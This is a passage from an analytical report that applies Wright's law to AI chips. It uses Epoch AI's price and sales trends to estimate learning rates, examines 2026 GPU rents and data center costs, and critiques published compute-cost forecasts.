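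Rents can rise this far because supply responds slowly. The number of chips in the world is nearly fixed in any given month, and new memory factories take years to build. If customers want more computing than exists, rents rise until some of them give up. The rent then depends on what the last successful bidder will pay, not directly on the owner's cost. High profits attract investment, so cost matters again once suppliers can build enough to bring rents back down.

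The bidders who set the price in 2026 were willing to pay far more than the basic cost of computing. In the interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel put that cost at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt of power. Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. If a B200 and its share of the server draw about 1.8 kilowatts, a rent of $6.75 an hour comes to about $33 million per megawatt a year. That is far above the cost but below what Anthropic could earn with the computing, so the company had reason to keep renting.

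Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026) offers another explanation for the demand for older chips. Ornn calculates that a company can run open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on rented chips for $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens if it keeps the chips fully busy. It argues that this gives old hardware a longer useful life. Ornn has a commercial interest in the rental market, but the rise in the H100's rent is consistent with its argument.

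The last column of the table shows that newer chips still made computing cheaper in relative terms. A customer who moved from an H100 to a B200 in September would have paid 19% less for the same peak 8-bit speed. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but rented for 39% more, mainly because of its extra memory.

None of this contradicts Wright's law, which does not predict rents during a shortage, but it does limit the law's usefulness. A company that budgeted for its computing rents to fall 27% a year, as the law predicts at a learning rate of 20%, would have been badly short of money in 2026. Purchase prices may also have changed, but Epoch AI's price study ends in 2025, so it cannot show whether the shortage raised them.

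### The whole data center

A chip needs a server, a network, a building and electricity. *The finances of AI*, Epoch AI's summary of its work, puts the cost of building a data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment at $38 billion and the cost of running it at $0.9 billion a year. Servers account for 60% of the total cost of ownership.

Epoch AI combines the two kinds of cost by spreading the construction cost over the life of the equipment and adding the cost of financing. Each $1 billion of servers and network equipment counts as about $240 million a year. Buildings last longer, so each $1 billion of them counts as only $130 million a year. With running costs included, the total is about $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt. At 1.8 kilowatts per chip, this would be about $1.75 an hour per chip, close to SemiAnalysis's $1.86 for a GB200.

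Other estimates of the construction cost are broadly similar. When Epoch AI launched its data center database, it put the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, the research firm Bernstein estimates that mechanical and electrical systems such as generators, transformers and cooling account for close to a third of total spending.

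The annual cost depends heavily on how long the servers last. Epoch AI's estimate rises to about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts only three years, and falls to about $7 billion if the equipment lasts seven. The investor Michael Burry has accused large technology companies of overstating how long their chips last, which makes their profits look higher. The strong demand for four-year-old H100s in 2026 is evidence against a very short life, at least while new chips are scarce.

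When chip prices fall, the cost of a data center falls by a smaller percentage, because servers account for only 60% of it. If other costs stay the same, halving the cost of the servers cuts the total by 30%. A second halving would bring the total to 55% of its original level, and further reductions in server costs could never bring it below 40%.

In practice, new chips reduce some of the other costs too. According to the power ratings in Epoch AI's sales table, a B200 uses about 470 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with 700 for an H100. A data center of a given size can therefore hold about 50% more computing capacity. If server costs per H100-equivalent halved and all other costs fell in proportion to power use, the total cost per H100-equivalent would drop by 43% instead of 30%.

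The basic Wright's law calculation predicted that $100 million worth of computing would cost $53 million two years later. If server prices fall that much but nothing else in the data center gets cheaper, a company that spends $100 million on the whole facility would still pay about $72 million for the same capacity two years later.

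## Combining the two series: the learning rate for AI chips and its uncertainty

The growth of AI computing capacity and the fall in its price together imply a learning rate of roughly 20% to 25% per doubling of H100-equivalents, close to Wright's figure for aircraft labor and to the rate for solar modules. This agreement is weaker evidence for Wright's law than it seems, because a similar rate would appear whenever spending grows and chip design improves quickly. The AI data also allow one real test of whether production drives the price, and Wright's law does badly in it.

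### The calculation

When both trends are steady, the learning exponent is the ratio of their logarithms:

b = ln(annual growth in price-performance) / ln(annual growth in capacity)

Epoch AI finds that price-performance has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023 and that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The exponent is the ratio of the natural logarithms of these growth factors, 0.399/1.194, or 0.33, which gives a learning rate of 21%. With the 2.6-fold annual capacity growth that Epoch AI reported in November 2026, the learning rate is 25%. These learning rates are calculated here from trends that Epoch AI publishes separately, and are not its own estimates.

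The table extends the calculation to both ends of the 90% interval for price-performance, and to the 2.5-fold growth in quarterly additions since 2024.

| Annual growth in price-performance | Capacity grows 3.3-fold | Capacity grows 2.6-fold | Capacity grows 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 16% | 20% | 21% |
| 49% | 21% | 25% | 26% |
| 66% | 25% | 31% | 32% |

A longer record gives a similar learning rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers the largest AI computing systems from 2019 to early 2025. Among the leading systems, performance grew 2.5-fold a year and the cost of hardware grew 1.9-fold, so performance per dollar grew about 32% a year. Nvidia's installed capacity grew 2.3-fold a year over nearly the same period, according to Epoch AI. Combining the growth in performance per dollar with the growth in capacity gives a learning rate of 20%.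 This is a loose comparison, since the owners of the world's ten most powerful systems are not typical buyers.

### Matching the periods

The 21% and 25% learning rates both combine trends from different periods. The price series runs from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. The 3.3-fold trend starts a year earlier and measures the amount sold each quarter, while the 2.6-fold figure covers a single year, mostly after the price series ends. The 25% estimate therefore combines the rapid price fall of the Blackwell years with the slower growth that followed.

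Using the same 12 quarters for both series is fairer. Cumulative sales then grew about 4.2-fold a year, based on the sum of the quarterly sales in Epoch AI's table and a total of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. This gives a learning rate of 18%. Including 250,000 H100e for chips that Nvidia sold before the records begin lowers the growth to 3.6-fold a year and raises the learning rate to 19%.

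The choice matters because the capacity figures can cancel out of the forecast. This happens if an analyst derives the learning rate from 2.6-fold growth and then applies it to two more years of 2.6-fold growth. The predicted fall of 55% then just continues the price trend for two years, and the sales data add nothing to it.

With the matched learning rates of 18% to 19%, the sales data do affect the forecast. Capacity grew about fourfold a year while prices were falling, and it now grows 2.6-fold a year, so Wright's law predicts that the price will fall by 41% to 45% over two years instead of 55%. Whether this slower price decline is credible depends on whether production caused prices to fall.

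### A published estimate

ARK Investment Management, an investment firm, has published a much higher learning rate for AI chips. Downing (2022), in *Applying Wright's Law To AI Accelerators*, estimated that cost fell 37.5% with each doubling of production. At that rate, sevenfold growth in capacity would cut the cost of computing by 73%, compared with 48% at a learning rate of 21%.

The estimate uses five Nvidia chips, from the K80 (2014) to the H100 (2022). Downing measured each chip's output in "relative compute units", with one K80 equal to one unit. He then divided the total cost of owning the chip for three years, including power and cooling, by its number of units. The cost per unit fell from $11,408 to $59, or 48% a year. Together with the learning rate, this fall implies that the total number of units produced grew about 2.6-fold a year.

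Much of the result comes from the last chip, the H100. Downing counts an A100 as 38 units and an H100 as 587, a 15-fold improvement in one generation, but peak 8-bit speed improved only about threefold. Without the H100, the annual fall in cost in Downing's figures is 38% instead of 48%. Because the estimate depends this much on one chip out of five, it is not a good reason to reject the lower rates above.

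### Performance on both axes

All of these calculations use chip performance in both the cost and the production figures, and this overlap alone can create an apparent learning curve.

Pilz and colleagues found that the number of chips in leading supercomputers and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year. Suppose that the whole industry grew this way, that the price of a chip never changed, and that every improvement came from research that would have happened anyway.

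- Capacity grows by 1.6 × 1.6, or 2.56-fold, each year.
- The price of an H100-equivalent falls to 1/1.6, or 0.625, of its level the year before.
- The exponent is ln 1.6 / ln 2.56, which is exactly 0.5, so the learning rate is 29%.

None of that 29% comes from experience in making chips. Counting chips instead of H100-equivalents makes the result worse. The price still falls to 0.625 of its earlier level, but production grows only 1.6-fold, so the exponent is 1 and the learning rate is 50%.

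The general formula shows what the calculation measures. If the number of chips grows at a rate n, performance per chip at p and the price of a chip at q, all in logarithms, then

b = (p - q) / (n + p)

The same formula has a simpler form. Capacity sold equals spending times price-performance, so if spending grows at a rate s and price-performance at a,

b = a / (s + a)

As long as spending and price-performance are both growing, b must lie between 0 and 1, and the learning rate between 0 and 50%. If price-performance grows 49% a year, the formula gives a learning rate of 38% when spending grows 20% a year, 26% when it grows 70%, and 19% when it grows 150%. Technical progress is equally fast in all three cases. A learning rate near 20% therefore mostly reflects that spending on AI chips grew faster than their price-performance.

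The choice of unit can also change the learning rate. Capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in the year when peak 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold, a ratio of 1.77. As a rough illustration, suppose the annual growth factor for price-performance was also 1.77 times as large for agentic work. If 8-bit price-performance grew 44% a year, switching to the agentic unit would raise the learning rate from 23% to 35%, even though the factories and the money spent would be the same.

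Counting chips avoids having performance on both axes, but it does not solve this for the real data. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, cumulative sales in Epoch AI's table grew 16-fold in chips and 41-fold in H100e. Comparing price-performance in those two quarters gives a learning rate of 20% per doubling of chips and 16% per doubling of H100e. The gap is much wider over the last three quarters, when the rates are 54% for chips and 36% for H100e. In the third quarter of 2025 the industry sold only 9% more chips than three quarters earlier, with twice the computing power. Counting chips also treats one of Google's small TPUs as equal to a B300, which is about 13 times as fast.

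Wright's law could still hold for AI chips. If it does, the formula would recover the correct exponent, and faster growth in spending would bring faster growth in price-performance. With an exponent of a third and steady growth, price-performance should double whenever spending quadruples. The link between the two growth rates can be tested because spending on AI chips has not grown at a steady rate.

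### A test of timing

AI capacity grew fastest in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The improvement in price-performance came late, although most of it should have come early if production drives price-performance.

The table combines the price data with the sales table and splits the record at the second quarter of 2024, just before Blackwell chips arrived.

| | First quarter of 2023 to second of 2024 | Second quarter of 2024 to fourth of 2025 |
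|---|---|---|
| Growth in quarterly spending | 7.1-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Growth in cumulative H100e sold | 9-fold | 5.5-fold |
| Doublings | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Gain in price-performance | 6% | 138% |
| Implied learning rate | 2% | 30% |

At a learning rate of 21%, a ninefold increase in cumulative production should have more than doubled price-performance in the first period. The same pattern is weaker over whole years. Epoch AI calculates that a dollar bought 23% more performance in 2024 than in 2023, and 91% more in 2025 than in 2024, even though cumulative sales grew 4.4-fold during 2024 and only threefold during 2025.

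Changes in which chips buyers chose explain a little of this. In early 2023, almost a third of spending went to a mix of other chips, including Google's TPUs, which look cheap because Google pays no Nvidia margin. Buyers then shifted heavily to the H100, which lowered average performance per dollar. From 2024, the weak H20 lowered it further. Counting only Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200 raises the gain in the first period from 6% to 19%, still far short of a doubling.

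Someone who believes in the law could answer in three ways.

**Learning may take time to lower prices.** Engineers need years to study production, design a new chip and bring it to market. Assuming a one-year delay improves the fit. The ninefold growth in production up to mid-2024 then corresponds to the doubling of price-performance between early 2024 and mid-2025, which gives a learning rate of 21%. The next two quarters give 17%.

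The delay does not explain why price-performance was flat beforehand. In Epoch AI's older series, Nvidia's installed capacity grew between 2.3-fold and 2.7-fold every year from early 2019 to early 2023. At a learning rate of 20%, each year's growth should eventually have raised price-performance by at least 30%. Buyers in 2023 should therefore have seen large gains whether learning took one, two or three years to show, but they saw almost none. The analyst can also adjust the length of the delay after looking at the data, which makes a good fit less convincing.

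**Gains may arrive with each new generation.** This is a better answer, because Nvidia sold one main design from early 2023 to late 2024. Wright's law might hold across generations even if it fails from quarter to quarter.

Making more of the same chip did little to reduce its price. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million H100s and H200s, 4.6 times as many as by the end of 2023. Epoch AI's estimate of their price fell from about $30,000 to $26,000, or 18% after inflation. That is a learning rate of about 9%, less than half of the 20% that Irwin and Klenow found within generations of memory chips. Even the 9% is doubtful, because Epoch AI's ranges for the H100's price overlap ($27,000 to $35,000 in 2023 and $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025) and competition from Blackwell probably explains part of any decline.

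Nvidia's margins may have hidden a fall in costs. H100s were reportedly in short supply across the market in 2023, so Nvidia could have kept prices high while its costs fell, then cut prices when supply improved.

The later half of this explanation has some support, since designers earned less on each unit of computing in 2025. For the earlier half to be true, production costs per H100-equivalent must have fallen by about half between early 2023 and mid-2024. The design hardly changed during that time, so the savings would have had to come mainly from better yields and cheaper parts. For the B200, large improvements in both processor and packaging yields would cut production cost by only about 16%. The H100 has a different mix of parts, but a halving still seems unlikely.

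Production costs in 2025, the year when they are easiest to check, also give little support to a learning rate of 20%. The component cost of an H100-equivalent fell by only 4% to 12% that year while cumulative sales tripled, which implies a learning rate of 3% to 8%. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, but it would have to be much higher to match the 18% to 25% estimated from prices.

The second answer seems the most plausible because it fits the timing and doesn't assume any hidden costs. But if it is right, the 12 quarters of data provide much less evidence than they seem to.

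### Why 12 quarters are so little evidence

Most chips in the price series have a single price throughout, so the average changes mainly when buyers switch from one chip to another. The 12 quarterly figures are therefore not separate observations of technical progress. Comparing three simple explanations for the path of price-performance shows how little we can conclude from the data. Each row below gives the share of the variation in log price-performance that a straight line explains.

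| Explanation | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Cumulative H100e sold | 78% |
| Calendar time | 86% |
| Blackwell's share of spending | 98% |

Cumulative production does worst, although adding the missing early chips improves its figure to 82%. All three percentages would look respectable on a chart. Blackwell's share does well almost automatically, because the average rises when a better chip makes up more of it. The whole series essentially reflects the arrival of one product.

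Time and cumulative production are also nearly interchangeable here, since calendar time alone explains about 99% of the variation in the logarithm of cumulative sales. Fluctuations in growth can help separate the two. There was an unusually large fluctuation for AI chips in 2023, and price-performance did not respond as Wright's law predicts. But one fluctuation, in a market with a shortage and a single dominant seller, is not enough to reject the law either.

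Going further back adds only a few observations. Pilz and colleagues identify three notable chip generations between 2019 and early 2025, and Blackwell adds a fourth. Nvidia's V100 provided more than 90% of the computing power in their records until 2021, the A100 was the most common chip by 2023, and the H100 passed half of the total by July 2024.

The price data cover the last three of these generations, so they contain two generational steps. In early 2023, an H100 offered 27% more performance per dollar than an A100. Nvidia's installed capacity had grown tenfold between the A100's arrival in mid-2020 and the end of 2022, which gives a learning rate of 7%. In late 2024, a GB200 offered 91% more performance per dollar than an H100. Total capacity sold, including an allowance for early chips, had grown about 13-fold in the previous two years, which gives a learning rate of 16%.

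Both rates are below the 21% from the trends, partly because average price-performance also rose when buyers moved to the GB300 and to chips that Google and Amazon obtained at cost. More importantly, two steps are too few to establish a constant percentage per doubling, and the two rates differ by more than a factor of two.

The published interval for price-performance growth does not reflect this problem, because Epoch AI calculated it by resampling the same 12 quarters. Resampling gives a fair idea of how well a trend line fits those quarters, but not of how much better or worse the next generation of chips might be.

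### Which uncertainties matter most

Some sources of error affect a two-year forecast much more than others. The table starts from a learning rate of 21% and sevenfold growth in capacity, which together give a 48% fall in cost, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Source of uncertainty | What changes | Predicted fall over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular progress | Shocks of the size typical for technologies improving this fast | 7% to 71% |
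| Which cost | Production cost at its 2025 learning rate, or purchase price | 7% to 48% |
| Growth in sales, and what drives progress | Yearly sales stay at the 2025 level, and progress depends on production or on time | 24% to 55% |
| Past growth in price-performance | 36% or 66% a year | 39% to 56% |
| Past growth in capacity | 4.2-fold or 2.5-fold a year | 42% to 57% |
| Price of the H100 in 2023 | $24,000 or $30,000 | 42% to 48% |
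| Number format | Only 8-bit operations, or formats weighted by bits | 45% to 48% |
| Chips sold before 2022 | Left out or included, with matched periods | 42% to 45% |

The range for irregular progress comes from the formula that Farmer and Lafond tested on other technologies, using three past yearly changes and a volatility of 0.32 taken from those technologies. The actual result should fall within this range about two-thirds of the time. The range also includes errors in the estimated price trend, so it overlaps with the fourth row, and adding the rows would count some errors twice.

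The range in the second row would be even wider if it included rents, which rose in 2026. The third row assumes that capacity grows 2.3-fold instead of the sevenfold assumed at the start. The price then falls by 24% if production drives progress, but if time drives it, the price falls by 55% regardless of sales. These estimates are much closer if capacity keeps growing sevenfold, at 48% and 55%, so the unresolved question of whether production or time drives progress matters most when forecasting a slump.

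The price assumed for the H100 in 2023 has a moderate effect on the learning rate because the H100 dominated early spending. SemiAnalysis estimated in May 2023 that Nvidia charged about $24,000 for each H100 in an eight-chip server. Epoch AI found no other reports of such a low price at the time, and its price study uses $30,000. If the lower price applied to all of that year's sales, price-performance would have grown about 40% a year instead of 49%, and the learning rate would be 18% instead of 21%. The effect could be a little smaller, because a lower price also means that Nvidia sold more chips in 2023, so capacity grew more slowly afterwards.

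Problems with the chip count are among the smaller sources of uncertainty, although they take up most of the documentation behind these estimates. Anyone budgeting for AI hardware would gain more by first deciding whether to budget for buying or renting chips, and then allowing for prices to fall over two years by much more or much less than the 41% to 55% that the trends suggest.

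## Published forecasts: how the curve is used to project AI computing costs

Few published forecasts apply Wright's law to AI computing. In the most detailed one, the investment firm ARK predicted that prices would fall much faster than they have. A forecast that extrapolates time trends has been more accurate so far. But spending on AI chips has grown throughout, and the two approaches give very different forecasts only when growth slows.

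### ARK's forecast for 2030

In November 2022, Downing extended ARK's curve, which has a learning rate of 37.5%, and projected that the cost of owning a K80's worth of computing for three years would fall from $59 in 2022 to 5 cents in 2030.

At ARK's learning rate, a fall from $59 to 5 cents takes 15 doublings of cumulative production, so the forecast assumes that cumulative production grows about 3.7-fold a year for eight years. That was a good guess for the first few years, since Epoch AI's sales records imply growth of about 4.2-fold a year from 2023 to 2025.

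The price forecast did much worse. On a steady path to 5 cents, computing would have become about 11 times cheaper between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, but in Epoch AI's price record it became only 2.5 times cheaper. Slow sales cannot explain the miss, because applying a learning rate of 37.5% to actual sales would have given a 14-fold improvement.

This comparison is slightly unfair to ARK, because its unit accounts for faster memory and better connections, while Epoch AI's price record measures only arithmetic. Epoch AI's figures for agentic inference suggest that chips added in one recent year did about 2.25 times as much of that work per H100-equivalent as older chips. Even the generous adjustment of multiplying the whole gain by 2.25 gives only a 5.7-fold improvement. The true improvement in ARK's measure is probably smaller, because its costs also include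 power and cooling, which have fallen more slowly than chip prices.

The error most likely arose because ARK rated the H100 as equal to 15 A100s, which made the curve too steep. The H100's price matters less. Downing assumed $19,500 and Epoch AI uses $30,000 for 2023, but using the higher price changes ARK's historical rate of decline by less than two percentage points a year.

If computing is now 2.5 times cheaper than when ARK made its forecast, the price of a K80's worth of computing would have to fall by about 71% a year from the end of 2025 to reach ARK's figure of 5 cents by the end of 2030. At the 33% a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, it would cost about $3.20 by then, more than 60 times ARK's figure.

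Downing also expected AI hardware revenue to reach $1.7 trillion by 2030. At 5 cents per K80, that would buy the equivalent of 58 billion H100s by ARK's own conversion. The world will have the equivalent of about 52 million at the end of 2026 if growth continues at its recent rate. The revenue forecast looks plausible by itself, since AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, but combined with the 5-cent forecast it implies an absurd amount of computing.

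ARK manages funds that invest in technology companies, so it has a commercial interest in optimistic forecasts. It has since raised its learning rate. In the Milken Institute's *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (2026), the transcript of a panel on financial bubbles, ARK's founder Cathie Wood argues that AI is not a bubble and says that costs fall 54% with each cumulative doubling, for hardware and software combined.

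Wood's 54% learning rate includes gains from software. It cannot describe hardware alone, because any learning rate above 50% would mean that spending on chips fell as production grew, and spending has instead risen rapidly. Anyone who applied the 54% rate to sevenfold growth in chip capacity would wrongly predict that hardware gets 89% cheaper in two years.

### Where the figure of 0.2 doublings comes from

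A learning rate can also be stated as the number of doublings of production that halve the cost, which is 1/b. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note about how fast robots could multiply, uses this form. Its table gives 0.2 doublings for Moore's law, and a commenter discussing the note online took this as the figure for making computer chips. The price and sales trends for AI chips imply about 2.4 doublings, twelve times as many.

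| Product | Doublings to halve the cost | Exponent b | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, in Forethought's table | 0.2 | 5 | 97% |
| Hardware industries, in Forethought's table | 1 to 2.5 | 0.4 to 1 | 24% to 50% |
| Transistors | 1.2 | 0.84 | 44% |
| DRAM memory | 1.5 | 0.69 | 38% |
| AI chips since 2023 | 2.4 | 0.42 | 25% |
| Whole economy, in Forethought's table | 3 | 0.33 | 21% |

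The figure of 0.2 would give absurd results if it applied to production. Sevenfold growth in capacity over two years would make computing about 17,000 times cheaper, so what once cost $100 million would cost about $6,000.

Forethought took the number from a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort behind Moore's law grew about 18-fold, or roughly four doublings. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or 21 times over the period. Each doubling in transistors therefore took about 0.2 doublings of research effort. Forethought's column heading does not fit this row because it refers to doublings of production, not research effort.

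The gap between 0.2 and 2.4 mostly reflects how fast each quantity grew. Research effort rose by about 7% a year, while cumulative AI computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year. The slower the supposed cause grows, the larger its effect seems, which is also why milk production has an implausibly high learning rate. A second difference is that Bloom and colleagues tracked the number of transistors per chip rather than their cost.

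Forethought calls Moore's law an outlier and does not rely on it. It instead uses a range of one to five doublings of the robot population for each doubling of the population's growth rate. Even this range gives widely different results over a long extrapolation. In Forethought's example, a robot population that initially doubles every year grows from 100,000 to 100 trillion. By the end, it doubles every few days if each doubling of the growth rate takes five population doublings, every few hours if it takes three, and in less than a second if it takes one. The same problem would affect a forecast of AI computing costs over decades, because a small error in the learning rate compounds with every doubling.

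### A forecast from time trends

The AI 2027 project, which published a scenario of very rapid AI progress, made a detailed forecast of computing capacity without using Wright's law. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expected the world's capacity to grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027. Dean reached this number by multiplying two growth rates:

- Chip efficiency, meaning performance per unit of chip area, grows 1.35-fold a year. This extends a historical trend measured by Epoch AI.
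- The total area of chips produced grows 1.65-fold a year. Dean expected factories to double their output of packaging and high-bandwidth memory each year, then reduced the rate because newer chips are harder to make.

The table compares the April 2025 forecast with Epoch AI's sales records. The last column shows Dean's estimate of the total cost of owning an H100-equivalent.

| End of year | Dean's total (H100e) | Epoch AI's total (H100e) | Dean's cost per H100e |
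|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 million | 1.6 million | $50,000 |
| 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.9 million | $40,000 |
| 2025 | 18 million | 20 million | $25,000 |
| 2026 | 40 million | about 52 million at recent growth | $20,000 |
| 2027 | 100 million | | $15,000 |

Dean's forecast was close for 2025 and will probably be somewhat too low for 2026. Part of the difference in 2023 is due to early sales missing from Epoch AI's records. Dean's projected costs halve between 2023 and 2025, while Epoch AI's purchase prices fell by about 57%. The two agree reasonably well, considering that they measure different costs.

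Dean did not use a learning curve, but the forecast implies one. Capacity grows 25-fold from 2023 to 2027 while cost falls by 70%, which gives a learning rate of 23%, similar to that of solar modules.

Dean expected the growth of chip production to slow after 2027, from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year, because AI would by then use a large share of the most advanced factories. If efficiency kept improving 1.35-fold, new capacity would grow about 1.7-fold a year. Under Wright's law, slower growth in production would also make costs fall more slowly.

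### What happens if spending stops growing

One participant in an online forum discussion about AI after 2028 argued that progress will slow sharply once companies can no longer increase their spending. The computing power of the largest AI training systems has grown about 3.55-fold a year, mostly because companies have spent more on them. The participant expected these systems to cost about $140 billion each by 2028. If spending then levels off, the only remaining source of growth would be price-performance, which improves about 1.4-fold a year. A 2,000-fold increase in computing power would then take more than 22 years instead of six.

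This is a time-trend forecast, because it assumes that chips keep improving at the same rate no matter how much companies spend. Another participant objected that chip progress depends on spending. If chip sales stop growing, research funding stops growing too, and improvements in hardware could drop to almost nothing.

The first participant agreed that this was possible but thought the old trend was still a sensible starting point. Moore's law has continued even though people have always found it hard to predict what would sustain it. New chip technology takes many years to develop, so research funded during the boom could keep producing gains well into the 2030s. Others pointed out that phone makers might fund enough research to keep transistors shrinking, and that Nvidia's profit margins would probably fall. Lower margins would help only once, and the first participant calculated that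 eliminating all avoidable margins would save less than three of the 22 years.

Wright's law makes a specific prediction for this case. With constant spending, the capacity added each year is proportional to price-performance, and price-performance rises as X^b. Solving for the improvement in price-performance after t years gives

improvement = [1 + (1 - b)gt]^(b/(1 - b))

Here g is the logarithmic growth rate of cumulative production when spending levels off, which is 0.96 if capacity was growing 2.6-fold a year. With b = 0.42, price-performance still improves by 38% in the first year, almost the same as on the old trend, because cumulative production keeps growing quickly for a while. By the tenth year, the annual improvement falls to about 7%.

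Research by Bloom and colleagues suggests a third answer. In their model, each doubling of technology makes further progress slightly harder, so a constant research effort produces smaller and smaller yearly gains. Using the figure of 0.2, if progress starts at 1.4-fold a year and research effort stops growing, the yearly gain falls from 40% to about 22% after a decade. The table shows how many times cheaper computing becomes under each theory.

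| What drives progress | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative production (b = 0.42) | 2.6 times | 3.9 times |
| Research effort, held constant | 4.3 times | 13 times |
| Time (1.4-fold a year) | 5.4 times | 29 times |

The research model supports a middle position in the forum debate. If the research budget stopped growing, progress would slow, but there is no reason to expect it to stop. It would slow much more if companies cut research. However, the model is based on the number of transistors on a chip, and Nvidia's prices also depend on memory, packaging and competition.

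### A slowdown in capacity growth

The same disagreement appears if capacity growth falls from 2.6-fold to 1.5-fold a year. Five years of 1.5-fold growth increases total capacity 7.6-fold. Under Wright's law, with the exponent of 0.42 from the recent trends, computing would then get 2.3 times cheaper (7.6^0.42 ≈ 2.3). If price-performance instead keeps growing 49% a year, computing gets 7.3 times cheaper over the same period.

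The table shows the cost of computing power that initially costs $100 million. The middle column assumes that experience and time contribute equally to the fall in cost, as they did in American military production during the Second World War.

| Years later | Wright's law | Equal split | Time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $84 million | $75 million | $67 million |
| 2 | $71 million | $57 million | $45 million |
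| 3 | $60 million | $43 million | $30 million |
| 5 | $43 million | $24 million | $14 million |

A company that relied on the time trend could budget only a third of what it needed after five years. If growth stayed at 2.6-fold, the time trend and Wright's law would give the same forecast, because the Wright's law exponent is calculated from the same trends.

If growth in installed capacity slowed to 1.5-fold a year, sales would first fall by about a fifth and then grow by 50% a year. Buyers could pay for this growth without raising their annual spending if prices followed the time trend, but they would have to spend over a quarter more each year if prices followed Wright's law. A forecaster who starts from a spending budget therefore needs a price model to estimate capacity.

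Even a real slowdown of this kind might not show which model is right. After five years, the two predictions would differ by a factor of about three. By the error formula that Farmer and Lafond tested, a forecast based on only three past yearly changes has a typical error of about the same size for a technology as volatile as AI chips. One unusually good or bad chip generation could hide the difference.

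### How much of the fall in AI prices comes from hardware

The price of running AI models has fallen much faster than the price of chips. In *The plunging price of thought*, a study for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) in mathematics, science and games. From 2023, that cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

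The growth rates of different causes multiply, so their shares have to be compared on a logarithmic scale. A 1.49-fold yearly gain in hardware price-performance accounts for

ln 1.49 / ln 13 = 0.16

or about a sixth of the total. At this rate, it would take more than six years of hardware progress to match one year of the fall that Roodman measured. Without any hardware progress, the cost would still have fallen almost ninefold a year.

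The two rates cover different periods, since the hardware figure ends in 2025 and Roodman's data continue into 2026, when chip rental prices were rising. The calculation also leaves out an indirect effect of hardware. Cheaper chips let developers use more computing for training, which can produce small models that perform as well as older, larger ones, so part of the remaining five-sixths also depends on hardware.

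Hardware's share of the fall in cost grows as a given level of performance gets older. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of a given level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Hardware progress at 49% a year would account for 9% of the early fall and 26% of the later one. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition removes it.

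Benchmarks may also exaggerate the decline in costs. Developers often make cheap models by distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* warns that such models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle in other uses. Costs have also fallen unevenly on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026) reports that they changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

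Roodman's study also finds that AI gets cheaper six times as fast as computing in general, measured on a logarithmic scale. But the computing data end in 2001, so the comparison provides no evidence about AI chips. It implies that computing became about 1.5 times cheaper each year, which happens to be close to the recent rate.

Other studies find slower declines, which would make hardware more important. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the cost of a given benchmark score fell fivefold to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To separate the causes, they looked only at open-weight models, which any company can run, so competition should keep prices near cost. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left about a threefold gain each year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

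Two studies estimate price indices, which track the broader market rather than the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Both use regressions to measure how the price per token changes when capability stays the same. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which gives more weight to heavily used models and also adjusts for features such as speed, finds a fall of 71% a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that list prices fall about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%.

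| Study | What it prices | Period | Times cheaper each year | Share equal to a 49% hardware gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | From 2023 | 13 | 16% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 | 17% to 25% |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | Tokens, weighted by use | February 2024 to October 2026 | 3.4 | 32% |
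| Zhu | Tokens, list prices | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 | 78% |

The last column assumes that sellers pass on the whole hardware gain, which they may not do. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026. The figures of 13 and 1.7 differ largely because Roodman follows the cheapest model that can do the job, while Zhu follows prices across all the models on sale, including many of poor value. Roodman's method also counts savings when a model needs fewer tokens to answer. Zhu could not establish a fall in the cost per completed task, but had data on only 14 of the 87 best-value models in Epoch AI's dataset, too few to test Roodman's result.

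ARK Invest gives hardware a larger role than Roodman's figures suggest. It estimates that training costs halve every six months and attributes about half of the decline to hardware, which would make hardware about twice as cost-effective each year. It cites, for example, the H200, which has about 75% more memory than the H100 and, by ARK's account, twice the peak inference performance. A price per H100-equivalent leaves out this improvement.

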